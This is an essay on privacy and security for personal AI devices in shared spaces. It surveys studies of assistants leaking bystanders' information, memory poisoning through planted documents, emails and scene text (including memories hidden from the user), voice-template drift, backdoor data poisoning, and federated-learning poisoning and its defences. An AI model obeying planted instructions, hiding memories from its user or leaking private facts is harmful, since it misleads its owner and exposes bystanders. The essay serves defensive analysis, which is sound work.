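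Two of OpenAI's privacy rules conflict here. One forbids the assistant to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, though what counts as private depends partly on context. The other tells it to transform material the user supplies, even if the material is sensitive. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and the assistant should extract everyone's name, class year and phone number, on the reasoning that someone who already has the information gains little from a new format. A host who asks for a summary of last night's dinner could rely on that reasoning. It is weaker for a search across six months of transcripts, because the host may have every line and still have no practical way to find what Ana said in June without the model.

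The rules on sending information elsewhere would help Ana more. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to post a summary of customer feedback on a public blog, and the assistant should first propose removing identifying details. By analogy, the on-device model should hesitate before putting Ana's diagnosis in an email to a mutual friend. But if the host insists on telling people, the model may only advise against it. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of morality and says they should never contact a user's peer on their own initiative to resolve a problem, so the model should not warn Ana.

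OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec, most recently on 18 August 2026. The main changes it lists concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about what the assistant can do, and none is about people who are present but give it no instructions.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. The code's core philosophy puts people first, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control and is meant to guide models from 2027. Human control is a good principle for deciding between a person and an AI system, but it doesn't help much at Ana's dinner, where two people disagree and the device could be fully under human control whichever of them it obeyed.

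### How assistants handle secrets in tests

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI has since released to measure how well models follow its rules. A perfect score would show that a model obeys the chain of command, but Ana isn't part of that chain, so the score alone wouldn't show that the model treated her well.

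Shao, Li and colleagues tested contextual norms directly in *PrivacyLens* (2024). They turned 493 privacy norms into short stories and then into simulated tasks in which an assistant reads someone's messages or files and writes an email or a post. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did much better when asked whether sharing the information would be acceptable. A vendor could therefore get excellent answers to such questions and still ship a device that puts Ana's diagnosis in an email.

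*Privacy in Action* (2025) suggests that a simple check can close part of this gap. Before acting, the assistant lists each flow of information, including who the information is about and who would receive it, and judges whether the flow is appropriate. On the PrivacyLens tasks, this cut leaks by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 from about a third of cases to about 8%. Contextual integrity therefore seems to work reasonably well as a checklist, whatever problems it has as a complete theory.

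Long-term memory makes the task harder. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on invented users with more than 100 stored facts each. Some of those facts were necessary for each task, and others were improper to share. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the facts it should have withheld. GPT-5 improperly revealed 0.1% after one task, but 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when it ran each prompt five times. It leaked different facts on different runs, so a single clean test is weak evidence of how a wristband that drafts messages every day will behave. Asking the models for more privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

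Those facts were about the user, whom the assistant is supposed to serve. *MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer to a conflict between people. Its 200 tasks require several AI agents to cooperate while each guards private information that matters to the outcome. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, although both were explicitly told not to reveal it.

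Models have improved greatly since 2025, and the newest may leak much less. But the models that fit on a phone are far smaller than GPT-5 and probably leak more. None of these tests includes a guest who objects out loud while the owner wants to continue, so they measure discretion much better than whose side the assistant takes.

### Whose preferences did the device learn?

Every rule so far depends on the model knowing what its owner wants. A device that learns this from a shared room may accidentally treat someone else's wishes as the owner's. (Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem.) Early users of Bee found that it mistook background media for real speech, so even a television may affect what the device learns.

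Suppose a device estimates how often its owner chooses meat for dinner. The owner does so at a true rate $p_o$ and the owner's partner at a rate $p_b$, and a share $m$ of the choices that the device credits to the owner are really the partner's. With enough data, the estimate settles at

$$\hat{p} = (1-m)\,p_o + m\,p_b$$

If the owner is a vegetarian, the partner chooses meat 80% of the time, and $m$ is 30%, the device concludes that the owner wants meat 24% of the time. Recording for another year would reduce random error but not this error, which depends only on how often the device confuses the two people and how much they differ.

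Mistaking a partner's habits for the owner's can harm both people. The owner gets worse suggestions, and the device stores the partner's habits for almost no benefit. In the film-tagging test by Geyko and colleagues, someone else's history barely improved accuracy. Mistakes about health information are more serious. A device that attributed Ana's remark to her host might start treating the host as having epilepsy, and the host might not notice until an odd suggestion appeared.

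Better speaker recognition would reduce $m$, but devices usually achieve it by keeping a voice template for everyone in the home, which again means collecting more data about bystanders. A device could instead keep only the owner's template and discard every voice that doesn't match. That is better for guests, but the device would lose the meaning of many of the owner's remarks, such as "Yes, let's do that" in reply to a guest's suggestion.

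Even with perfect recognition, a device could misread its owner's preferences, because people act differently in company. An owner who plays loud music whenever a flatmate is home may hate it. Economists face the same difficulty with family spending, which usually reflects a compromise between family members. Pierre-André Chiappori showed in 1988 that researchers can learn a good deal about each person's preferences if they observe some choices that affect only one member of the household. A personal device could apply the same idea by giving more weight to what the owner chooses alone. It would then learn less at dinner parties, which would also serve the guests' interests.

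Gao and colleagues list understanding users and their context over time, and offering help without being asked, among the main research directions for smart glasses. Misattribution will matter more as devices gain these abilities. An owner can easily ignore a bad recipe suggestion, but might not notice in time that the device had accepted an invitation that only their partner wanted.

### When the vendor is a principal too

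Anthropic openly lists itself among Claude's principals, above operators and users, and OpenAI reserves the top two levels of its chain of command for its own rules. Some of this priority protects bystanders, because a vendor's rules can stop an owner from using a device to hurt them. The vendor becomes an unstated principal when the device serves the vendor's interests in a choice the owner believes is made for the owner's sake.

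This can happen even if the vendor's interests have very little weight. Suppose a device maximises $U_o(a) + \lambda\,U_v(a)$, where $U_v$ is the benefit to the vendor and $\lambda$ is tiny. On anything the owner cares about, $\lambda$ makes almost no difference. But most owners hardly care whether the device keeps recordings for 30 days or a year, so the vendor's preference determines which it does, even though Ana may care a great deal. Defaults therefore matter most to bystanders in the settings that owners never open.

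The vendor can also benefit through training. Anthropic's terms, as the policy tracker ConductAtlas quotes them, allow the company to train models on users' materials unless they opt out, and in some cases even if they do, such as when they give feedback. The account holder makes that choice. A host who opted out but then rated a summary of the dinner might still hand over Ana's words. The company can use them to improve its products, while the host gets at most a slightly better model some months later.

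Advertising is the easiest case to recognise, though not always from the model's answers. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue or to steer people towards paid plans against their interests. In its example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the assistant should point out that the free plan may be enough. The company can still sell advertising. According to The Keyword, OpenAI updated its US privacy policy on 30 April 2026 to disclose that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares limited identifiers, such as cookie and device IDs, with marketing partners. This shows that an assistant can follow a strict rule against selling while its maker earns money from the person using it, but it is not evidence that OpenAI gives advertisers the contents of anyone's conversations.

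Meta goes further by using conversations with its AI to personalise adverts. The company says it does not use sensitive topics, including health, for this, so a question about Ana's seizures should not affect the adverts. But if her host asks the glasses which hiking boots to buy her, the advertising system could treat the host as a hiker even though the boots are a present for Ana, and Meta profits from the guess whether or not it is right.

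In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose forbidding companies to design products or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Such a duty could remove much of $\lambda$ from the owner's device. But because it rests on trust that the company has invited, it fits the owner better than Ana, who chose to trust only her host. A vendor perfectly loyal to the host might even serve her worse, if the host wanted to keep everything.

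Ana would gain more from limits on what the vendor can do with the data. Google has promised not to train on the images that its new glasses send to Gemini, or use them to target adverts, which removes two reasons for the company to keep more data than the owner needs. That helps Ana whether or not her host has read the settings.

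## Can someone in the surroundings corrupt what a personal model learns?

A device can mistake a partner's habits for its owner's. Someone nearby could also deliberately corrupt what it learns, without touching it or knowing the owner's password. The attacker only has to control something the device takes as input, such as a sign in a shop window, a remark across the table, a voice on television or a document the owner opens.

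*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 widely used AI models with text planted in real scenes, some photographed through smart glasses. The text could steer the models, and wearers did not notice it. Many such tricks work only once. If a tourist's glasses misread a doctored menu, the tourist gets a bad translation, and the harm ends with that meal. But if the glasses save what they read, the effect can continue after the meal.

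Security researchers usually separate attacks on a finished model's input from data poisoning, which alters the examples a model trains on, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. Attacks on personal memory fit neither category well, because a planted note can affect answers for months without changing the model's weights. OWASP, a software-security organisation, treats them separately as memory poisoning, which *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes as persistent corruption of an agent's memory that influences its later decisions. Planted notes do not reliably lose their effect with use, and in several of the tests in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) they still worked after five harmless tasks.

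### A stranger's words, filed as the owner's wish

An assistant with a memory reads documents and transcripts, picks out what seems useful about its owner, and saves it in short notes such as "prefers window seats". The notes often omit where the information came from. If somebody planted a sentence in the text, the assistant may save it as the owner's own preference and act on it weeks later.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested this with 700 pairs, each made up of a realistic document and a false memory. The attacker could act only through a document that the user gave to the assistant. They could not see the model's weights, its instructions or the user's stored notes, and took no part in the later conversation.

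When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For memories designed to make the assistant take some action, such as sending files to an outside address, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. Saved memories mainly affected conversations about related subjects. Across the six models, a document planted a memory that then changed the assistant's behaviour in 41% to 74% of related conversations and at most 1% of unrelated ones. For memories designed to cause actions, the range was 3% to 66% on related tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 planted the memory on each. Because they chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, this shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

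An email can also corrupt what an assistant remembers. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), an attack succeeded only if a single email planted a memory, kept the assistant from mentioning it to the user, and changed what the assistant did later. Attacks succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on the personal agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

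The planted note can corrupt what the model learns without making a false claim that the owner could check. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested planted preferences such as "keep it brief". Two of the five models saved the planted line as the user's own preference every time, then left critical information out of most later answers, usually with no sign that anything was missing. The planted preferences also affected choices that depend on the user's values. Two models never picked an option without explaining the trade-off when their memory was neutral, but did so in 80% to 95% of answers after a preference was planted. If someone taught the host's device to skip warnings, it could recommend a nightclub for Ana's birthday without mentioning the strobe lights.

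These attacks used written text, and speech is probably harder to use. A spoken instruction has to be transcribed correctly, and the owner may hear it and dismiss it. But the owner may be out of the room, and a device may mistake background media for conversation, as Bee did. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) warns that in a shared home or car, a stored preference can remain after the person who voiced it has left and later affect somebody else.

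### A voice template that drifts

People's voices and faces change, so a device that never updates its enrolment template gradually stops recognising its owner. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on real recordings in *From Voiceprints to User Entities*. With a fixed template, a voice-recognition system rejected 29.8% of genuine samples within a day of enrolment and 55.6% after about a year.

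The usual remedy is to average each newly accepted sample into the template. If $c$ is the template, $n$ the number of samples so far and $e$ the new sample, the update is

$$c \;\leftarrow\; \frac{n\,c + e}{n+1}$$

If the device wrongly accepts somebody else's voice, the template moves slightly towards that voice, so the device is more likely to accept it again. Early mistakes do the most damage because the second sample counts for half of the average, while the hundredth counts for only one percent.

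Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on conversations with synthetic voices, in which the system used a speaker's voice to choose whose memories to open. The test had no attacker, so all the contamination was accidental. The system opened the wrong person's memories for 115 of 4,113 questions when it updated a voice template after every match, and for none when it updated only after a closer match. This stricter rule protects the template, but a voice that matched loosely could still add facts to the owner's memory, and the system did not automatically correct facts it had filed under the wrong person.

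Deliberate attacks on voice recognition can do far more damage if the attacker has enough access. In *SyntheticPop*, Jamdar and Belman (2025) reported a success rate above 95% against a system that checks how a speaker pronounces certain sounds, and they cut its accuracy from 69% to 14%. But they controlled 20% of the training data, a larger share than any dinner guest controls.

Older research on face recognition studied something closer to an attacker who merely stands in front of a camera. In 2012 Biggio, Fumera and colleagues gradually poisoned the stored faces of a simple system that updated itself. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) extended the attack to modern neural networks, assuming that the attacker knew the network and its update rule but not the victim's stored face template. When the attacker did not know the network and practised on a substitute, about 15% of attacks succeeded.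 That rate is low for a burglar but worrying if the attacker is a flatmate who can keep trying. Once the system accepts the flatmate as the owner, any defence that relies on recognising the owner's voice or face also fails.

### False examples in an adapter

If the records that train an adapter include text planted by another person, the adapter learns from that text too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of access an attacker might have. Someone in the room has only one of these, the ability to tamper with training data. The others require access to the weights, to a service that trains models, or to a site where people download ready-made adapters.

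The clearest measurement comes from *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool built to protect writers. The researchers rewrote training questions so that models would learn badly from them, without knowing which model someone would train on the text, or how. In one test, they mixed 200 rewritten school science questions with 800 ordinary ones from a similar source. The trained model's accuracy on new science questions fell from 91.2% to 40.8%, almost as low as when they had rewritten every question.

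It is uncertain whether a phone's model would be affected as much. Li, Liu and colleagues found that one kind of backdoor, planted in one language and triggered in another, failed completely on models with one to four billion parameters, although earlier work had reported near-perfect success on larger ones. They also found that training only on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour. So if an assistant starts to act oddly, its owner can't conclude that somebody tampered with it.

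Some research models keep learning during use, adjusting their weights to whatever input they receive. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) shows that an attacker can give such a model backdoor-like behaviour during ordinary use, without access to its original training. A phone that learned continuously from its microphone could have the same weakness.

### What 250 documents mean for one household

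Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the absolute number of planted examples matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to plant a certain percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that a poisoned model would write normally unless the trigger appeared. With 250 such documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

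Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Years of genuine records may therefore do little to protect an owner from a few hundred planted ones.

The number 250 doesn't carry over to a household, though. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is more than the entire 340,000-token update that one Android phone completed without a cooler. On the iPhone that trained on 405 records, 250 planted ones would make up 62% of the data. Short remarks might also teach a model less than long documents, and Souly and colleagues did not test adapters trained on one person's history. But the iPhone made three passes over its records,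 so it would train on each planted one three times.

As a rough guess, an attacker would need tens or hundreds of examples, because 200 were enough for TextCloak's rewritten questions. A passer-by can't supply that many, but a flatmate who added three remarks every evening would reach 250 in twelve weeks. Even then, success against a particular household is hard to predict, because published success rates are usually averages over many targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that these averages hide how much harder some targets are than others.

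Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. This might help a phone that learns only from each day's new records, but it wouldn't help one that retrains on its whole history every time, since the planted records would still be there.

### One device and no reviewer

A company that trains a shared model can filter the data, test the result and compare it with the previous version. A personal model usually gets none of these checks. It has one user and no identical copy elsewhere. Its data is also private, so a security team can't notice a planted remark, just as contractors can't read Ana's.

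The owner can't review changes reliably, especially when they are slow. If an assistant recommends a different brand of coffee every month, the owner may think it has learned something. *SuperLocalMemory* considers gradual attacks the hardest to detect. In these attacks, the source behaves well for a long time first. The paper also argues that local storage removes the risk of remote tampering through the cloud, because no remote agent can write to the store unless the user starts the process. That is a real advantage, but if a microphone fills the store automatically, anyone within earshot can write to it.

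Corrupting a personal model takes patience, however, and affects only one household unless the device sends what it learned to a shared model. A criminal who wants money from thousands of people will usually find email easier. More likely attackers are people with a personal motive and regular access, such as a controlling partner, a resentful colleague or a relative who hopes to influence a will. Advertisers are an exception, because one television advertisement can reach a million living rooms and try to corrupt every device's model in the same way.

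### Labels, owner checks and a way back

The simplest defence is to record who said something, when, and whether the owner confirmed it. A note that "the owner prefers short answers" is much less dangerous if it also shows that the statement came from a web page. But devices tend to merge and shorten their notes, and a summary can hide a statement's source, date or later correction, which *Voice Agents* (2026) calls "provenance loss". Every summary therefore has to keep the labels. Detailed labels also reduce privacy, since "Ana, at dinner, 4 June" reveals more than an unattributed line. For security alone, a label that separates the owner from everyone else would often be enough.

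Labels help only if the assistant gives less authority to untrusted sources. Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside text as untrusted and told the models not to form memories from it. GPT-5.5 then saved 1.8% of the false preferences and beliefs, down from 99.8%, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved 68.2%. Another defence, which used automatically refined instructions, reduced the rate for Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to that defence. Even if a vendor chooses a model that resists current attacks well, it would still have to test the model against new ones.

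Voice assistants can also limit what a memory can change. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) puts the system's core rules first, then the user's current request, then stored preferences, so that a remembered remark cannot override a safety rule. The agent in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) adds an inferred preference only after consistent evidence from several sessions, and cannot automatically restore one that the user has rejected. Requiring repeated evidence slows learning. It stops a single planted sentence, but not one that a flatmate repeats every evening, because the repetition supplies the required evidence.

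A stricter device would accept instructions only from its verified owner. *AuthGlass* (2025) describes smart glasses that first check that the sound comes from a live person wearing them, then compare the voice with the one the owner enrolled, and carry out a command only if both checks succeed. The first check matters because voices are easy to copy. In *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (2024), half of the commands that researchers synthesised from 30 seconds of a person's unrelated speech activated an assistant. But a cold or a noisy street can make the glasses reject their owner, and the checks don't protect against a poisoned document that the owner opens.

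An owner-only rule would also ignore Ana if she asked the device to forget her diagnosis. The device could still let people other than the owner lock a note until the owner decides what to do with it. A malicious guest could use this to cause some inconvenience, but not to rewrite the memory.

Asking the owner to confirm lasting changes would catch many planted notes, since most owners would reject one saying that they want their files sent to an unknown address. Owners who see ten such questions a day will soon approve them without reading, so the device should ask only about changes to permissions, payments, contacts and safety warnings. If a smart speaker asked aloud whether to remember what Ana had just said, she would also find out about the recording and could object, but earbuds would ask only the owner.

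If prevention fails, the owner can restore an earlier version of the model. A year of nightly copies of a 5-megabyte adapter would take only about 1.8 gigabytes. But the owner has to know when the tampering began, which is hard if it was gradual. Restoring an earlier version also erases whatever the device has properly learned since. If the device keeps what it learns in notes labelled by source, the owner can delete everything from one source and keep the rest. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) lists letting users inspect, correct and delete memories among the main challenges for such devices.

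Restoring an old copy could also bring back a remark that the host had deleted for Ana. The device would need a separate list of deletions to apply after every restoration, and that list should not repeat what she wanted deleted.

None of these defences is well proven. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found little work specifically on defending against memory poisoning, and no earlier study of how much such defences reduce an agent's usefulness when the poison arrives through its own tools.

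### When the bystander does the corrupting

A bystander who cannot refuse a recording might try to make it useless instead. Zhao and colleagues built TextCloak for people who publish text but do not want anyone to train a model on it. A language model produces several rewrites of each batch of text. The system briefly trains a stand-in model on each version and rewards the rewrites that make the stand-in perform worst, as long as they stay fluent and keep the meaning. In one maths problem, the tool inserted "After locating the other endpoint", which looks harmless to a reader but gives the model a misleading shortcut.

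Qwen3-8B averaged 51.7% across six sets of questions after training on the rewritten text, compared with 69.4% after training on the originals. Accuracy fell by 54.2 points on school science and 26.1 on medical questions, but only 4.0 on mathematics. Three human raters and three AI models together scored the rewritten text's usefulness at 2.91 out of 3, close to the 2.99 they gave the originals.

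TextCloak would do little for Ana, because she spoke her remark aloud and had no chance to rewrite it. Even if she had sent it as a text message, the rewriting would have preserved its meaning, so a personal memory would store her diagnosis just as clearly. Zhao and colleagues measured whether models became worse at answering questions, not whether they stopped memorising facts about people. A poisoned adapter might give her host bad medical advice and still complete the sentence "Ana has" with her diagnosis.

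The technique is nevertheless hard to tell apart from an attack, because both use ordinary-looking examples to damage a model without its trainer's knowledge. Zhao and colleagues call the person who alters the text the defender and the person who trains on it the attacker, while most work on poisoning reverses the terms.

A good aim does not fully justify corrupting what a model learns. A landlord who corrupts a tenant's record of a threat is also protecting himself. A guest who interferes with the model out of a reasonable wish for privacy could harm an owner who relies on the assistant for medical information.

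The stronger distinction is what each person has a right to control. Ana has a good claim to decide whether her own words train a model, and a vendor that trains on them without asking can hardly complain if they turn out to be useless. She has no similar claim over the host's other records, or over what the model could do before it was trained on her words. By this standard, TextCloak sometimes goes too far. In school science, the model scored 78.7% before any training and 37.7% after training on the rewritten text, so it lost much of the ability it already had. In mathematics, the model still improved from 20.7% to 34.5%, so the unauthorised trainer benefited. Protection that respected both people's rights would leave the model's performance roughly unchanged.

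Discarding every voice except the owner's before training would achieve that without poisoning the data, and it would exclude both Ana's words and a hostile guest's.

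## Can poisoned surroundings spread to other people's models through federated learning?

A flatmate who corrupts the model on one phone harms only one household, as long as the phone doesn't share its updates. If the phone takes part in federated learning, its updates go into a shared model, so the tampering could also affect models in homes the attacker has never visited.

Bad updates can come from malicious or honest clients. An attacker who controls a malicious client can try to corrupt the shared model by sending any update, including one that no real data would produce. An honest client runs the vendor's software as intended, but an attacker may have contaminated some of the data it trains on, probably without the owner's knowledge. Malicious clients can do more damage, but the attacker must first take over the devices, which contaminating data does not require.

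Attackers can aim for general damage, which makes the model worse at everything, or for a backdoor, which leaves it working normally until a trigger appears. Studies of federated poisoning seem to contradict each other partly because some measure general damage and others backdoors.

### What one device can do to an average

Plain averaging doesn't limit how far a single update can move the shared model. Suppose 1,000 smart speakers each send a change to one weight, and 999 of them send 0.01. If the last one sends 500, the average change is about 0.5, roughly 50 times what it would be without that speaker.

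The usual remedy is clipping, also called norm-bounding. The server picks a maximum length $C$ and shrinks any update $u_k$ that exceeds it:

$$\tilde u_k = u_k \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{C}{\lVert u_k \rVert}\right)$$

When the server averages clipped updates from $n$ clients, a single client can shift the average by at most $C/n$. If $C$ is 0.05 in the speaker example, clipping reduces the update of 500 to 0.05, which moves the average by only 0.00005. Clipping leaves the honest clients' updates of 0.01 unchanged.

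This limit assumes that every client has equal weight. Federated averaging normally gives more weight to clients with more examples, so a device that claimed a thousand times as many examples as other devices would regain much of its influence. The server therefore has to cap the weights too.

Clipping also does little against a group of devices, so an attacker gains more from making their updates agree than from enlarging any one of them. If $m$ of $n$ clients pull in the same direction, they can move the average by $mC/n$, so 300 speakers out of 1,000 can move it by $0.3C$. The quirks of honest devices mostly cancel out. If 1,000 updates of length $C$ pointed in random directions, their average would have a length of about $C/\sqrt{1000}$, or $0.03C$, and 32 devices pulling in the same direction could move the average that far.

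### Why a billion phones are hard to poison

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued that most research on poisoning had assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. Two of the four authors worked at Google. Attack studies often assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of clients. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which had about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. Buying them would cost more than $6 billion at the paper's estimate of $25 per phone.

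The paper set upper limits of 0.1% of clients for an attacker who tampers with data and 0.01% for one who takes full control of devices. For Gboard, that would still mean a million compromised phones in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

The researchers then simulated attacks on the model's overall accuracy, with between 1,000 and 34,000 clients. When 0.1% of clients trained on mislabelled data and the server used plain averaging with no defence, accuracy on a benchmark of handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 81.4%. When attackers fully controlled 0.01% of clients, it fell to 73.4%. These figures are uncertain, because a later passage in the paper gives losses of about five points for bad data and two for full control. With clipping, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

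Much of this robustness comes from how the server chooses clients. If it picks 50 at random for each round and 0.1% of all clients are bad, about 95% of rounds contain no bad client. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked well against mislabelled data.

These results are reassuring about general damage, though a small loss can still matter. As Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a vendor whose model reaches 81% cannot know that it would otherwise have reached 83%. They did not test backdoors. Their ceiling of 0.1% is based on how hard it is to compromise devices, but a poisoned broadcast or web page might reach far more devices without the attacker compromising any.

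### Backdoors under realistic conditions

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of backdoors. Their software, TFLlib, simulated 100 clients and chose ten at random for each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and these could not inflate their updates to gain influence. Clients also differed in their data, computing speed and connections. The server had no defence against poisoning.

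Many earlier studies guaranteed the attacker a place in every round. If each round instead picks ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have at least four among those picked in 99% of rounds. An attack that needs one particular client to be picked in five consecutive rounds has a one in 100,000 chance.

Under idealised conditions, several of the six attacks tested worked almost every time on many of the datasets. Their success under realistic conditions depended heavily on the attack and the data. On a set of hospital records, one attack remained strong while three others became much weaker. On shopping records, one attack did well at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, which a vendor would probably notice. Adding more malicious clients did not always help the attacker.

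So idealised tests often overstate the risk, but several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles under the "realistic" conditions. Those conditions favoured the attacker in one way, since even 1% of clients is ten times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical for attacks using bad data.

### Ten honest clients

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied backdoors in federated learning without malicious clients. They planted examples in the data of ten honest clients that paired a trigger in the question with a reply chosen by the attacker. In one illustration, the reply ends by urging the user to click on a malicious link. The clients then trained adapters for two seven-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, on trivia questions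 for 100 rounds.

When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked in 92.8% to 99.5% of tests, depending on the model, the questions and the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly. With 2% poisoned, the backdoor still worked more than 70% of the time, and from 6% upwards its success rate levelled off near 95%. As a trigger, the everyday word "Firstly" worked about as well as meaningless strings like "tq". An ordinary word is easier to hide in a web page or a remark, and users will often set off the backdoor by accident.

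When 10% of each affected client's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time with one client in ten affected and more than 60% of the time with four in ten affected. In the second case, 4% of all the data was poisoned. When every client had some poisoned data, poisoning only 2% of the total produced a stronger backdoor. This comparison is rough because it combines two experiments, but it suggests that an attacker does better by spreading poison thinly over many devices.

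To explain this, Zhao and colleagues split the update from an affected client into three parts:

$$\Delta_k \;\approx\; (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{backdoor}} + \text{noise}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the update that comes from the poisoned examples. The backdoor parts point in nearly the same direction on every affected client, so averaging preserves them while canceling much of the noise. The researchers measure this effect with a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the combined update along the backdoor's direction by its squared length in all other directions. If those lengths are 3 and 4, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56.

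During training, the ratio rose quickly and then fell. Once the model had learned the backdoor, it needed little further change, so the affected clients' updates began to look ordinary again. A vendor that starts inspecting updates late in training may find nothing, even though the backdoor is in place. The vendor couldn't use the ratio to detect the backdoor either, since calculating it requires knowing which clients are affected.

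The paper's abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but its results support a narrower claim. Two of the three defences tested, Krum and FreqFed, kept the backdoor's success close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. Krum favours updates close to the others, and FreqFed looks for frequency patterns in the updates. The third, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates to the real ones and did not keep the backdoor's success that low. All three failed once more than half the clients were affected, which is roughly what one would expect of Krum and FreqFed because they rely on the majority being clean.

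Krum may also lower ordinary accuracy much more on personal devices than in this test, where the drop was only a point or two but the ten clients had similar data. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tried it on image recognition with 1,000 clients whose data differed, accuracy was 46.9%, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. Households differ a lot, and a rule that favours typical updates discards much of what a model could learn from unusual ones.

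### Why the results differ

| Study | Clients | Source of the poison | Attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 1,000 to 34,000, simulated | Bad data on 0.1% of clients | General damage | Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on one benchmark |
| Chen and colleagues | 100, simulated | 1% to 10% malicious clients | Backdoor | Strong on some data, weak or unstable on the rest |
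| Zhao and colleagues | 10, all honest | 10% of every client's data | Backdoor | Worked in about 93% to 99% of tests |

Scale explains part of the difference. One bad client is a tenth of a ten-client system but one billionth of Gboard. Researchers who work with large language models use few clients because each needs a powerful processor, so their results apply better to a group of companies training together than to a million phones. Federated systems on phones have mostly trained much smaller models.

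The attacker's aim also matters. Every honest client's updates work against general damage to the model, but they do little to correct a backdoor, because it only adds a response to an input that those clients may never see.

But the largest difference is probably how much the bad updates agreed. In the simulation of general damage, a few bad clients were scattered among many clean ones, and most rounds included none of them. In the ten-client experiment, every client had learned the same association from the same attacker, so every round reinforced it.

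It is still unclear whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or only a certain number of examples. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more when one company trained a model on a single dataset. If that also holds for federated learning, a larger system would offer less protection than the smaller share of poisoned data suggests. But the result with one affected client in ten points the other way, since concentrating the poison on a single device had almost no effect.

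### When would many devices learn the same poison?

For ordinary owners, the risk depends on how often many devices encounter the same poisoned sign, broadcast or web page and then train on it. None of these studies reports a field test of such exposure, so the scenarios below are inferences with invented numbers.

A sign is probably the weakest source of poisoning. If a million owners of smart glasses take part in federated learning and 20,000 of them pass a doctored poster in a railway station, only 2% of clients are exposed. In the ten-client experiment, even 10% was not enough. Each pair of glasses would also capture the poster only a few times among thousands of other images.

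A television advertisement could reach 40% of homes in one evening. With that share of clients poisoned, the backdoor in the experiment worked more than 60% of the time, but only because poisoned examples made up a tenth of each affected client's data. For a speaker that trains on 1,000 clips, that would mean about 100 clips from the advertiser. A single showing would not supply that many, but a jingle that plays every evening for months might.

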